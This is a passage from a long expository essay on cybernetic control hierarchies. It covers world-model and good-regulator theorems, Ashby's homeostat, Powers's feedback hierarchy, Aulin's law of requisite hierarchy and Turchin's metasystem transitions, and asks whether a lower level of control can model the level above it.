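Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. Above that level, an agent could choose between the two goals by tossing a coin, which would reveal nothing about what it knows. Cifuentes also drops the assumption that the agent sees the state, and finds that the agent must know the probabilities even if every state looks the same to it. This strange result arises because the goals are defined in terms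 of the true states, so the agent may achieve one without noticing. Cifuentes notes that if the goals are instead defined in terms of the agent's observations, the agent can be optimal without knowing the world behind them.

These theorems show that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the environment. Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent uses this information to plan. The term "world model" is also used loosely. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people apply it to everything from video generators to learned simulators, and can regard even a bare policy for choosing actions as containing one. Still, an agent that reliably picks the likelier of two events is in effect answering questions about its environment, so it comes closer to Minsky's definition of a model than a fixed list of responses does.

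### Reading a model into a regulator

A regulator with one simple task may also have something we could call a model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a theorem that covers every regulator, but the model is partly the observer's work. They treat the agent and its environment as two deterministic machines that change state in discrete steps. An observer specifies which combined states count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of good combined states that the pair never leaves once it has entered.

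An example is a simple thermostat that warms a room by one degree per step when it is on and lets it cool by one degree per step when it is off. It switches off at 19 degrees, switches on at 17, and doesn't change at 18. The thermostat and room then cycle through four combinations: on at 17, on at 18, off at 19 and off at 18. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 17 or 18, and "off" as the belief that it is at 18 or 19. These beliefs update correctly with each new reading. For example, when the thermostat is on, the next temperature must be 18 or 19. If it is 19, the thermostat switches off, and the belief assigned to "off" includes 19.

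Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can attribute to it beliefs about the environment that update consistently and never fall outside its goal. The theorem holds even if the agent cannot see the whole environment or is not as simple as possible. But the resulting model can be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer can attribute to it only one belief, which never changes. A detective whose beliefs change with every clue also satisfies the theorem, so satisfying it does not show how much a regulator knows.

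Virgo and colleagues' definition also treats agent and environment almost identically. We call one machine the regulator because we have decided to treat it as having the goal. In the example, the same four combinations would let an observer interpret a room at 17 degrees as "believing" that the thermostat is on, and a room at 19 as "believing" that it is off. The control loop has a similar symmetry, but Heylighen and Joslyn decided which side is the controller by comparing the two sides' power, whereas Virgo and colleagues leave the choice to the observer.

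### Why the results run mostly downwards

Apart from the observer's reading, these theorems all show that a system that succeeds at something carries information about whatever its success depends on. For a controller, this includes the system it controls. A manager who wants the office at 18 degrees by nine o'clock has to allow for how the thermostat and the boiler will respond to the dial. The thermostat's success depends on the room and the set-point, and it would work equally well whether the manager chose 18 to save fuel, to protect the pipes or by mistake. None of the theorems shows that a system must model another just because the other sets its goals.

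The internal model principle comes closest to showing that the lower level needs a model of the higher one. A controller that follows a changing set-point perfectly must contain a copy of the set-point's dynamics, and in a hierarchy the set-point comes from above. If the manager lowered the setting by one degree every hour, a controller that tracked it without error would need a part that could produce a signal changing at a constant rate. That part would model the pattern in the manager's orders but not the reasons for them, since two managers with different reasons could give the same orders.

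The theorem of Richens and colleagues can also apply upwards, because a governor can be part of an agent's environment. Suppose an employee has to achieve many long sequences of goals in a building where the manager's decisions affect which ones succeed. If the building and the manager together satisfy the theorem's assumptions, the employee's choices must contain information about how the manager tends to act. But she needs this information because her tasks are so varied, and she would need it just as much if the manager were a colleague with no authority over her.

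A governed part with a narrow job can therefore do that job without a model of its governor. The stronger claim that it could not form such a model would need a separate argument about what the part can observe, remember and compute.

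## Control loops above control loops

A thermostat can work without a model of the manager, but only while its wiring suits the building. If someone crosses the wires, it heats a warm room and lets a cold one get colder. Its own loop cannot correct this, because every wrong action still follows its rule. A second loop could correct it by detecting bad results and changing the first loop in response. Ashby's *Design for a Brain* (1952) showed that such a second loop needs little information.

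### A fast loop and a slow one

Ashby's standard example is a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. It may walk almost into the flames, spit at them, dab at them with a paw, or crouch and stalk them. Later it settles at a distance where it is neither too hot nor too cold. Ashby wanted to explain in purely mechanical terms why the kitten's behavior usually changes for the better.

His explanation uses two loops. *The ECCO System*, a work on control in complex organizations, quotes his description of them. The first carries ordinary information from the eyes, ears and joints, and the animal acts on it from moment to moment. The second runs through the essential variables, such as skin temperature, which must stay within limits for the animal to survive. It carries only whether those variables have left their limits. If they have, the animal changes its way of behaving; otherwise, it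 keeps the same one.

Ashby divides a system into main variables, which an observer can watch, and settings that change only in jumps. While the settings stay fixed, each state of the main variables leads to one definite next state. Certain extreme states are critical, and if the system reaches one, a setting jumps and the main variables start to follow a different pattern. If that pattern also leads to a critical state, a setting jumps again. The jumps stop only when the system arrives at a pattern that keeps it away from the critical states, so it settles into a stable pattern even though no single jump is directed towards one. Ashby calls such a system ultrastable. In an animal, the critical states must lie well inside the limits of survival, or the animal would die before its behaviour changed.

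The two loops handle different kinds of disturbance. In lecture notes on Ashby's theory, Di Paolo (2006) distinguishes frequent small pushes to the main variables from occasional lasting changes in conditions. The fast loop can deal with a draught, but in a new building the second loop may need to change the settings. Di Paolo adds that the mechanisms in real organisms have yet to be specified.

### The homeostat

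Ashby built a machine called the homeostat to test his reasoning. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The further a magnet turned from its central position, the more current its unit sent to the other three, and the currents that a unit received turned its own magnet. Each connection had one setting for the direction of the current's effect and another for its strength. With some combinations of settings, the magnets returned to the centre after a push, but with others each movement caused a larger one.

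An operator could choose the settings by hand or leave them to a rotary switch on each unit. Each switch had 25 positions, so the four switches gave 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. Ashby took the values for the positions from a published table of random numbers. A switch stayed where it was until its unit's magnet had turned about 45 degrees from the centre. A relay then closed, and the switch kept stepping to the next position for as long as the magnet stayed that far out.

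In the simplest test, a single unit acted on itself. Ashby pushed the magnet and it came back. He then reversed the connection, so that any deviation grew. The magnet ran past the limit, the switch moved one position, and the new setting happened to restore stability. After a second reversal, three positions failed before a fourth worked. With two units, he reversed the effect of the first on the second by hand. The first unit's switch then moved to a setting that reversed the effect of the second on the first, which cancelled the change. He also tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, which he had not thought of doing when he built the machine. The switches stepped to settings that were stable with the fibre in place, and the system became unstable when he removed it.

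An automatic pilot connected backwards to the ailerons will increase every roll until the aircraft crashes. Ashby argued that a homeostat in the same position would, in principle, change its settings until the aircraft levelled out. This presumably assumes that the aircraft has enough height.

The slow loop does this with one bit of information for each unit: whether the magnet has passed the limit. It gets no information about which connection is at fault, or that someone has reversed one. The search takes time and has only a limited range of remedies to try. Each additional unit would multiply the combinations by 25, and if no combination were stable, the search would never end. Ashby found the principle inadequate for large classes of systems and spent several later chapters on improvements. *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent* (2024) puts a more general limit on higher levels with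 a theorem called *The Law of the Stack*. Under this theorem, a layer's adaptability depends on how loosely constrained the layer below it is.

The homeostat's lower loop always has the same goal, to bring the magnets to the centre, whether or not it succeeds. The upper loop's switches change only how the magnets affect each other. A manager who turns a dial governs differently, by changing the goal.

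### Goals as outputs

Powers, Clark and McFarland (1960), in *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior*, built a model of a person out of loops that set goals for other loops. William Powers and R. K. Clark were physicists, and they described each loop with four equations:

f = F(v),  e = r − f,  o = O(e),  v = E(o)

Here v is a variable in the environment, f is the feedback signal that the senses produce from it, r is the set-point, e is the error and o is the output. If r changes slowly, the loop makes f follow r.

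The lowest loops in the model act on the muscles. Many of them affect the same part of the environment and so disturb one another, which means a second level has to coordinate them. Powers and colleagues point out that feedback systems with joined outputs tend to go into violent conflict, so the second level can't simply add its own force to theirs. The only workable place for it to intervene is r, so its output becomes the set-point of the first level. The same arrangement repeats at each higher level. Principia Cybernetica's *Control hierarchy* gives an everyday example: the goal of staying alive sets the goal of having enough water, which sets the goals of drinking a glass, bringing it to the lips and keeping the hand steady.

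Each loop also sends a copy of its feedback signal to the level above. The higher level's perception is built from these copies and from some sensory signals that no lower loop controls. Powers and colleagues write that for any one system "nothing else exists" beyond its own incoming signals. They apply this to the top of the hierarchy as well as the bottom, so even the systems that deal with other people have no direct access to what is happening outside.

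In their model, each loop also records its past feedback signals, and the level above selects one of these recordings to serve as r. An order can therefore only give the lower loop a goal that it has sensed before. The loop that steadies the hand might receive the remembered feeling of a steady hand, but it could not receive thirst, because thirst was never among its signals.

A separate system in the model changes the loops themselves, much as the homeostat's switches do. It monitors basic physiological states, compares them with inborn reference levels and reorganizes connections in the nervous system, largely at random, at a rate roughly proportional to the error. One person can therefore contain both kinds of control, with some loops setting goals and another changing the connections.

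The paper describes a model but does not test it. Powers and colleagues assume that all these loops are stable together, because people usually are stable, and remark that they would give up if they had to design such a system. In *Levels of HPCT*, a short summary of the later theory, Nickols (2016) likewise writes that Powers "speculated" about the hierarchy. The argument for sending orders through the set-point is an engineering argument, so it does not depend on whether the brain is built this way.

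### A thermostat with two targets

The smallest complete example comes from Principia Cybernetica. An infrared sensor detects whether anyone is in a room. The upper loop sets the thermostat to a higher temperature if someone is there and a lower one if not. The upper loop's goal is to keep occupants comfortable without wasting fuel.

Suppose T1 is 20 degrees, T2 is 17, and the thermostat checks the room every ten minutes. Between checks, the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off.

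| Time | Anyone in the room? | Set-point | Room | Heater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | yes | 20 | 18 | on |
| 9:10 | yes | 20 | 19 | on |
| 9:20 | yes | 20 | 20 | off |
| 9:30 | no | 17 | 19 | off |
| 9:40 | no | 17 | 18 | off |
| 9:50 | no | 17 | 17 | off |
| 10:00 | no | 17 | 16 | on |
| 10:10 | yes | 20 | 17 | on |

The thermostat receives only two of these columns, the set-point and the room temperature. At 9:30 the set-point drops from 20 to 17. The thermostat receives no signal that the people have left, that fuel costs money, or that the set-point will rise again when they return.

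### How many levels

A designer could put a third loop above the sensor, perhaps one that changed T1 and T2 with the season, and a fourth above that. Aulin's law of requisite hierarchy concerns how many levels a system needs. Under the law, as quoted in Joslyn's *Law of Requisite Hierarchy* (1993), the weaker the available regulators are on average, and the greater their uncertainty, the more hierarchy the system needs to achieve the same result.

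Aulin starts from the entropy form of Ashby's law. In the notation used earlier, the version that *The ECCO System* quotes is

H(Y) = H(D) − H_eff(R) − K, where H_eff(R) = H(R) − H(R|D)

Y is the outcome, and H_eff(R) is the regulator's effective ability. A regulator with eight equally common responses has three bits of variety, but if it has one bit of uncertainty about the right response, its effective ability is two bits.

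The formula covers a single regulator, so calculating the number of levels requires a further assumption. Suppose six bits of disturbance remain after buffering and each level removes two of the bits left by the levels below. Three levels are then enough. If each level removes only one bit, the system needs six.

More levels also mean more noise, corruption and delay in the perceptions and orders that pass through them, according to Principia Cybernetica. If each of five levels takes a day to pass on a message, a report takes five days to reach the top and the order takes another five to come down. These losses can cancel the benefit of adding levels. Suppose they leave each level able to remove only 70% as many bits as the level below it. If the first level removes two bits, the system needs seven levels instead of three to remove all six. If the first level removes one bit, the total can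 never exceed 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 bits, so no number of levels is enough. These figures are only illustrative, but the possibility of such a limit is why Aulin was right to add "if possible at all" to one statement of his law.

Principia Cybernetica therefore recommends making each level as capable as possible and keeping the number of levels small. It suggests that companies have been removing layers of management because education and technology have made individuals better regulators. Aulin presented the law as part of a theory of social classes in *The Law of Requisite Hierarchy* (Aulin-Ahmavaara, 1979). *Self-Steering and Social Hierarchy* (van der Zouwen, 1983) summarizes his conclusion that the more a society produces per head, the less hierarchy it needs. But the formula has no term for production, so this conclusion depends on a separate claim that people in more productive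 societies regulate their affairs better.

*The ECCO System* questions whether weak regulators need governors. If they have too few responses, an organization can train them and give them more authority. If they don't know how their actions affect one another, it may do better to connect them directly. For example, when several departments work on a product in turn, the first may make choices that suit its own part but unknowingly leave the last with no acceptable options. If all the departments plan together and each has a veto, like a homeostat unit whose magnet has gone too far, they can look for a plan that suits everyone. This is a good reply to Aulin where the departments together know enough, but a layer of supervisors may still help where they do not. Some levels also remain, since every homeostat unit has a slow loop above its fast one, and *The ECCO System* keeps a hierarchy for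 setting goals.

### Missing access

An observer who could see only the room temperature and the heater in the table above would find the heater's behaviour puzzling, because the room is at 19 degrees at both 9:10 and 9:30, but the heater is on the first time and off the second. More generally, Ashby wrote that if an observer cannot see the settings that jump, a change from one form of behaviour to another "will seem to be spontaneous", even in a completely determinate machine. He thought this could reconcile those who held that living things are determinate with those who held that they can change spontaneously, since the two groups might be talking about different sets of variables.

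Such an observer can still infer a lot. Ashby imagines a pharmacologist who finds that a drug slows a frog's heart in every test one day and speeds it up in every test the next morning. Some variable must have changed overnight but stayed constant during each set of tests, because the results within each set were consistent. The pharmacologist can therefore infer that a hidden setting exists and roughly when it changed, without knowing what it is or what changed it.

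The thermostat receives the setting but not the reason for it. In the table, 17 always means an empty room, so anyone who knew the code could work out the sensor's signal from the dial. Suppose instead that the upper loop sets the dial to 20 only when the room is occupied and fuel is cheap, and to 17 otherwise. A setting of 17 could then mean three things: an empty room with cheap fuel, an empty room with expensive fuel, or an occupied room with expensive fuel. No calculation on that number alone can tell them apart, however powerful the computer. Two more wires, one carrying the sensor's signal and one the price of fuel, would remove the ambiguity.

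A governed system can sometimes get this information without a new wire. Powers and colleagues explain how an outsider can discover what a system controls: guess at a variable, disturb it in different ways, and see whether the system counteracts the disturbances. A tenant who suspects that the manager is trying to limit the fuel bill could leave a window open for a week in winter. If the manager responds to the higher bill by turning the dial down, that gives her guess some support. She would need to repeat the test with other disturbances, because the manager might have turned the dial down for another reason.

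This kind of opacity arises when the lower level doesn't receive the relevant signals, so a new channel can remove it if the lower level can use what the channel carries. The office thermostat could not use a signal carrying the price of fuel, because it only compares one number with another. Ashby gives the example of an engine driver who closes the throttle at a red light and opens it at a green one. The driver's safety depends on neurons that individually cannot form a concept of "red" or "train", and sending each of them more signals about the railway would not change that. The tenant, however, could understand a short note from the manager explaining why the dial is at 17, and use it to decide whether to bring a jumper.

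The higher level also lacks access to some of what happens below it. A homeostat switch receives one bit about its magnet. In Powers's hierarchy, the higher level receives the lower loops' feedback signals but not the events that produced them. The upper loop in the thermostat example receives even less, because its sensor detects people, not temperature. If the boiler broke down, the upper loop would keep the target at 20 degrees while the people in the room got colder. Sending it a temperature signal would fix this problem, but a higher level that received every signal from below would have to process them all, and one of the main reasons for having a lower level is to spare it that work.

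## The metasystem transition

Turchin's theory of the metasystem transition describes how levels of control form without anyone putting them in place, as the nervous system formed above the cells of the body and custom formed above the members of a tribe. By contrast, a designer put the infrared sensor above the thermostat, and an employer put the manager above the dial. If a higher level grew out of the systems it now governs, those systems may have a better chance of understanding it than a thermostat has of understanding a manager. Or they may have a worse chance, because nobody designed the level and so nobody ever knew the reasons for it.

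### Turchin's definition

The definition in Principia Cybernetica's *The Metasystem Transition* starts with a system S of any kind, such as a single cell. Suppose that there is some way of making copies of S, perhaps with variations. Unite the copies in a larger system, S′, and add a mechanism that controls how they behave and how S′ produces more of them. S′ is then a metasystem with respect to S, and its creation is a metasystem transition. In symbols,

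S′ = C ∗ (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ)

where C is the new mechanism and the asterisk means that it controls the systems in the brackets.

The original system S is the scope of the transition, and the number of united systems, n, is its scale. When a government forms an army from 10,000 conscripts, the scope is one conscript and the scale is 10,000. The smallest possible scale is one, as when an infrared sensor sets the target of a single thermostat. The thermostat isn't copied, but the sensor adds a level of control, so this counts as a transition.

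The controlling mechanism need not be a separate organ. According to Principia Cybernetica, the mechanism in the first multicellular organisms was only whatever held the cells together, and it worked by the laws of nature. Tissues, organs, hormones and nerves came with later transitions.

Turchin summarizes a transition in a formula:

control of A = A′

Here A is the activity at the top level before the transition, and A′ is the activity of the new level that controls it. The formula describes what a system does, not how it is built, so we can apply it to a brain without knowing how the brain works.

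### From movement to culture

Turchin used the formula to describe a sequence from the first organs of motion to human society. Most of the examples in the last column are his.

| Control of | gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| position | movement | an animal that can contract its body |
| movement | irritability, or simple reflex | a hydra that shrinks into a ball when a needle pricks it |
| irritability | complex reflex | an ant that follows elaborate programs fixed at birth |
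| reflex | associating | a dog that learns which action brings food |
| associating | human thinking | a person who plans several steps ahead |
| thinking | culture | a language or a science that shapes what people think |

Each step makes something variable that used to be fixed. The ant's responses come from its genes, but the dog can learn new ones. The dog's associations come from its experience, while a person can form associations that experience never suggested.

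In *The Phenomenon of Science*, Turchin explains this last step with the example of a dog, a bench and a fence. The dog knows it can drag the bench. If someone puts the bench next to the fence, the dog will jump onto the bench and then over the fence. But it will not drag the bench to the fence unless someone has trained it to. To explain why, Turchin imagines an animal that knows where each of its possible actions leads. From situation A, a single action can take it to B, C or D. From B it can go on to E or F, and from D to any of four further situations, including I. Only situation I leads directly to Z.

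An animal is in situation A and wants to be in Z. No single action leads from A to Z, so it either does nothing or tries actions in no particular order. A person in the same situation imagines going from A to B and then to E or F, sees that neither helps, and continues until he finds the route A, D, I, Z. He applies trial and error to the associations between situations, and his failed attempts do him no harm because he only imagines them.

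Turchin called this account of thinking a hypothesis. He admitted that apes stack cubes to reach food and split a stick too thick to fit into a pipe. The ability therefore appears by degrees, and he placed the transition at the point when it became important for our ancestors' survival.

### From calculator to compiler

Principia Cybernetica also applies the formula to computers. A mechanical calculator's highest activity is carrying out the four operations of arithmetic, and its user decides which operation comes next. In John von Neumann's design, a program stored in memory as data selects the next operation, so the program forms a second level, above the arithmetic. Fortran, the first programming language that did not depend on a particular machine, added a third. A compiler translates a single line of Fortran, such as one that multiplies two numbers and adds another, into separate instructions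 for fetching, multiplying, adding and storing. The user remains above all three levels.

Turchin used "control" in a wider sense than cybernetics usually does. He treated regulation as only one kind of control, along with copying, varying and manipulating. A compiler fits his definition because it governs the production of programs, even though it stops once it has written a program and, unlike a thermostat, doesn't hold any variable near a goal.

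Storing programs as data also lets a lower level read a higher one. A program can examine the memory that holds another program, including the one that started it, if the designer permits this.

### Growth after a transition

Once a control mechanism has formed, the systems under it tend to multiply and become more varied. Principia Cybernetica's *Branching Growth of the Penultimate Level* presents this as a law, with "penultimate level" meaning the one just below the top. Extra copies of a system bring little benefit until something coordinates them. Once they are coordinated, a larger and more varied population makes a better control mechanism worth having. Each process strengthens the other, so growth speeds up, then slows as the system approaches a new equilibrium. For example, genetic molecules grew to many thousands of units after the genetic code appeared. Turchin thought the large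 human cerebral cortex was another example, since it probably stores the associations that human thinking controls.

The first version of the mechanism has to be small, because trial and error can search only a limited number of combinations. Evolution could test all 120 possible orders of five units, but only a tiny fraction of the more than 2 × 10¹⁸ orders of twenty.

This growth makes the whole system harder for any one unit to model. A conscript could keep track of the other nine soldiers in an army of ten, but not of everyone in an army of 10,000. His commander need not become harder to model, because an order to either advance or stay carries at most one bit, however many soldiers receive it. But if the law is right, the command will also become more elaborate as the army grows, and the conscript may be unable to keep up with that too.

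Some transitions make a series of others possible. In *From Step to Step*, Turchin compares this to a child at the bottom of a giant stone stairway. For years the child cannot reach even the second step, but once it can climb one step it can climb them all. His main example of this "stairway effect" is toolmaking. Someone makes tool B to work on material A, then tool C to make better versions of B, then tool D to improve C. The series can continue only inside a larger system that keeps providing the conditions for the next step. Turchin calls this an ultrametasystem. For toolmaking, it is all of human production, with people driving it.

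A transition can also happen far below the top of a system. Turchin imagines a part U inside V, which is inside W, which is inside the whole system X. If U undergoes a transition, V may work much better, W somewhat better and X only slightly better. If a company's engineer connects forty thermostats to one new controller, the company gains a level of control, but its directors may never notice.

### How a transition divides freedom

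A new level of control takes some freedom away from the systems below it. *Freedom and Constraint in a Metasystem Transition* (Joslyn, 1992) describes this as a division of freedom between the whole and its parts, with two extremes. In an isolated gas at equilibrium, the pressure and temperature stay constant while the molecules move as randomly as possible, so all the freedom belongs to the parts. In a machine, the structure forces each part along a fixed path. Heylighen, Joslyn and Turchin hold that a metasystem transition increases the whole system's freedom and adaptivity. For example, a conscript has fewer choices than a civilian, but his regiment can build a bridge in a night, which the same people could not do separately.

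How much freedom a part keeps also affects how much it can learn about its orders from its own behaviour. Suppose a commander orders a soldier to go left or right, with equal probability. If the soldier always obeys, his movements carry one bit of information about each order, so anyone who watches him knows what the order was. If he obeys three times in four, they carry about 0.19 bits. If he tosses a coin instead, they carry none. Tighter control makes the part's behaviour more informative about its orders, which is the opposite of what we would expect if being governed itself caused ignorance. The soldier's movements may still carry no information about the commander's reasons.

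In his contribution to the 1995 special issue *The Quantum of Evolution*, Heylighen rebuilt the theory on the concept of constraint. He defined a system as a constraint on variety. A set of traffic lights that shows only four of its eight possible combinations is a system in this sense. A metasystem constrains how such a constraint varies. If a control room switches the lights to flashing yellow every night and back to the normal cycle every morning, the set of permitted combinations changes according to a rule. Connecting two sets of lights so that they are never green together only adds a constraint between existing systems. Heylighen called this weaker kind of union a supersystem.

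Heylighen and Turchin disagreed about whether a human society is a metasystem or only a supersystem. Heylighen thought it was only a supersystem, because social integration constrains how people exchange thoughts but not how new systems of thinking develop. Turchin replied that society turns the thoughts of individuals into systems of thinking and implants them in the next generation. He added that one person alone could not create a culture in a million years. This last point shows only that people depend on the society that contains them, not that society controls them. His point about the next generation is better evidence of control, because parents and schools correct children whose thinking departs from what they expect.

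A metasystem may also have no governor for its members to understand. Principia Cybernetica treats sexual reproduction as a metasystem transition, with the species as the metasystem. No sexual organism makes an exact copy of itself, so only the species, with its more or less stable pool of genes, maintains itself over time. The species constrains which genes can combine, but nothing in it directs the combinations according to a plan.

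### Objections and replies

Turchin defined a new level broadly. He counted a hydrogen molecule as a metasystem because its shared electrons pull the two nuclei back towards their normal distance when they are displaced. By Joslyn's distinction between control and stability, the molecule seems stable rather than controlled, like a ball at the bottom of a valley. In *From Step to Step*, Turchin also suggests that any qualitative change comes from a metasystem transition at some level. If we accept this, no qualitative change could count as evidence against the theory.

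A defender could reply that the theory is a way of describing change and that we should judge it by how useful its descriptions are. A biologist can use the law of branching growth, for example, to decide what to look for after a new control mechanism appears. Heylighen's version also needs no sharp boundary between levels, because he treats transitions as periods of faster change within a continuous process. These replies are reasonable, but it remains difficult to use the theory to ask whether a lower level can understand a higher one, because what counts as the higher level may be an electron shell, which has no goals or reasons to understand.

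Another objection is that the theory assumes a direction of progress. Turchin used metasystem transitions to distinguish progress from regress, and he put science at the top of the known universe. Ranking organisms by their levels of control predictably puts humans above plankton, but ranking them by mass would give a different result. Principia Cybernetica's *The Cybernetic Manifesto*, which Turchin and Joslyn wrote in 1989, concedes that single-celled and primitive multicellular organisms still make up most living matter.

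Turchin accepted part of this. He described the law of evolution as probabilistic, ruling out some outcomes but guaranteeing none, and said he called the emergence of humanity progress because of his own values. Someone with other values can therefore accept his history of levels but reject his ranking of them. The *Manifesto* is less cautious and declares that whatever does not develop will perish. The survival of plankton is hard to reconcile with this claim unless "develop" means something other than adding levels of control.

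In a rival account, the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry use natural selection to explain the major transitions in evolution. Units that benefit from a group without contributing to it may leave more descendants than those that contribute. Any explanation based on natural selection has to deal with this problem, which Turchin's definition does not address.

Suppose ten cells can each make a substance that they all share. Making it uses 1 unit of a cell's energy and gives each of the ten cells 0.3 units. If all ten make it, each gains 3 − 1 = 2 units. If one cell stops, it gains 2.7 units while the others gain 1.7, so it divides faster and its descendants spread. Eventually no cell makes the substance and they all gain nothing. Now suppose the group has a mechanism that takes 1.2 units from any cell that stops. That cell now gains only 1.5 units, less than the 1.7 the others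 gain, so cooperation can last.

Heylighen and Campbell (1995), in *Selection of Organization at the Social Level*, make a similar argument about societies. Competition between similar systems prevents the group from reaching the best result for everyone, and shared controls can make cooperation possible. People continue to compete with those they cooperate with, so human societies remain only weakly integrated. Sharov (1998), in *Metasystem Transitions in Biology*, likewise argues that the success of any transition depends on whether cooperation between the components is evolutionarily stable. He describes a second route, symbiosis, in which different organisms combine. Turchin's definition does not obviously cover this, because it starts with copies of a single system.

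Turchin could answer that his theory never excluded selection, since the *Manifesto* places the major transitions within the trial and error of natural selection. The two accounts agree about the general process, but the selection account also explains why some new levels last and others fall apart, while Turchin's formula describes a level once it exists.

### Passages on opacity

According to the Principia Cybernetica *Manifesto*, a metasystem transition is by definition a creative act. A system's internal structure or logic cannot direct the transition by itself, and the causes must come from outside, from "above". This might seem to support the view that a system cannot understand anything above it.

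This claim is about what causes a transition, and it implies little about what anyone can know. Astronomers can predict an eclipse without being able to cause it. The claim is also true only by definition. Elsewhere, in *The Phenomenon of Science*, Turchin says that creativity always goes beyond the framework of the existing system, and he equates it with the metasystem transition. If a system's own logic were enough to direct a change, he would not call it a transition. The word "above" is also puzzling, because the new level does not exist before the transition. Turchin writes that culture generated its next level, critical thinking, "within itself".

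The theory's supporters also did not treat future levels as unknowable. The *Manifesto* predicts that some people will one day form "super-beings" by connecting their nervous systems directly. *Towards a Theory of Meta-System Transitions* (Heylighen and Joslyn, 1995) claims that the theory can help us anticipate the next level of organization. These forecasts may well be wrong, but anyone who makes them assumes that people can form at least a rough model of a level above their own.

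Turchin's history of moral norms describes a case closer to real opacity. In early societies, he writes, social norms held the place that instincts hold in an animal, and individuals perceived them as "given and beyond doubt". The norms changed over time, but the people who followed them were not conscious of changing them. With critical thinking, people realized that their desires came partly from their upbringing and that they could change those desires by reflection. They could then examine and choose their norms.

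Before this change, people could presumably state the norms and predict what would happen to someone who broke them, but they could not explain why they had these norms and not others. Unlike the thermostat, they could not have got the answer through an extra wire from the manager, because nobody had chosen the norms for a reason.

Turchin thought that contact between cultures helped people to question their beliefs. Ashby's example of the two prisoners suggests why this might work. The message "I am well" conveys little if the prisoner could have sent nothing else. Similarly, someone who has met only one set of norms has no alternatives to compare them with. A traveller who finds that people elsewhere marry, trade or bury their dead differently learns that his own customs are one possibility among several, and he can then compare their effects.

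If Turchin's history is right, this opacity did not come from the limits of the human brain. He held that humans had reached their modern biological form by about 40,000 years ago, long before critical thinking appeared, so people with the same kind of brain first took their norms for granted and later examined them. His account is a broad sketch, though, and it is hard to know whether anyone in an early society doubted a custom.

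A person can understand a law without escaping it. Someone who studies the law against theft can still go to prison for stealing. He may also help to change the law, so there are two relations of control, one in each direction. A defender of opacity could point out that critical thinking was itself a metasystem transition, and conclude that people came to understand their norms only by rising above them, but this example counts against that conclusion.

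Turchin writes that critical thinking also leads people to ask what they ought to want, once they know that they can change what they want. He thought that knowledge alone could never answer this, because a goal can be deduced only from another goal. People could learn from a complete history of their society how they came to have their norms, but they would still have to decide whether to keep them.

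## The argument that a lower level cannot model a higher one

If Turchin's history of norms is right, people came to understand rules that had governed them for generations. A defender of opacity might still claim that no lower level can model the level above it, however much it learns. Neither Ashby nor Principia Cybernetica appears to state such a theorem. In the passages of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* where it would fit most naturally, on very large systems and on sealed boxes, Ashby writes only that a system's size does not by itself invalidate his theorems, although it may affect whether they apply to a real system. Principia Cybernetica holds that a higher control level must appear when there is too much variety for one regulator, but this claim is about regulation and does not address whether the lower level can understand the higher one.

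The nearest statement of this argument is in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ*, which uses "global brain" to mean the network that all people form together with their computers and communication links. The FAQ asks whether we will be able to understand this network's thinking. It answers that the network's conclusions will in practice be too complex for one person, because they draw on the knowledge and intentions of millions, but that there is no limit in principle on understanding any specific conclusion. The full list of reasons would be too long, but an intelligent network should be able to shorten it to the most important ones. This is almost the opposite of a proof that a lower level cannot understand a higher one. The intelligent web that the page describes also contains its users and may be more capable than they are, but it hardly controls them, because it only gives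 advice that they can ignore.

We therefore have to reconstruct the argument for opacity ourselves. The most promising version counts states.

### The capacity argument

1. A complete model of a system needs at least as many distinguishable states as the system has.
2. A whole has more states than any of its parts.
3. So no part holds a complete model of the whole.

The argument is valid. If a part has eight states and the whole has sixteen, at least one state of the part must stand for two or more states of the whole, however we match them up. When the part is in that state, its state does not determine which of those states the whole is in.

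The second premise has exceptions. If two thermostats always switch together, the pair has only two states, the same number as each thermostat alone, so each is trivially a complete model of the pair. This happens only when the state of one part determines the state of every other part, so the premise holds for any organism or society.

The conclusion is much narrower than the original claim because it rules out only a complete model. A model that was right about 999,999 units but omitted the last would not count as complete. The argument also concerns a system's state at one moment, not the rule by which that state changes. If each lamp in a row of a million copies what its left-hand neighbour was doing one step earlier, recording which lamps are on takes up to a million bits, but the rule fits in a sentence. Anyone who knows the rule can predict lamp 5,000 a hundred steps ahead by looking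 at lamp 4,900 now. But *The Structure of Opacity*, a 2025 essay, points out that someone who knows a system's exact laws may still have to work through every step to learn the outcome.

Most importantly, the argument is about parts and wholes, not about governors and what they govern. The office manager is as much a part of the building's heating arrangement as the tenant is, so he has no complete model of it either. A conclusion about governors would require the further premise that a governor always has more states than what it governs. Ashby's law does not supply that premise, and a simple timer that set the dial would be a counterexample to it.

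### A poll of a million units

Suppose each of a million people will vote yes or no. Together they have 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, a number with 301,030 digits. No voter could keep all the votes in mind. But a voter who picks 1,000 people at random and asks them can estimate the share voting yes. If n is the size of the sample and p is the true share, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

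For p = 0.5 and n = 1,000, this comes to 0.031, so in about nineteen polls out of twenty the estimate will be within about 3 percentage points of the true share. The voter needs to remember only a count between 0 and 1,000, which takes ten bits. A sample of 1,000 would be almost exactly as accurate for a billion voters, because the size of the population hardly matters.

Useful models are usually partial in this way. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Knowledge* requires only a model of some part of reality from which the system can produce predictions. Ashby says that a tin mouse may be a satisfactory model of a living one if we ignore that one is made of tin and the other of protein. An engineer treats the girders of a bridge as his units because he would never finish if he considered every atom.

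A partial model is adequate only for some questions. If the true share is 51%, a poll of 1,000 people cannot reliably show which side is ahead. To reduce the margin of error to half a percentage point, the voter would need to ask about 38,000 people, which is still less than 4% of the population.

### Studying a system level by level

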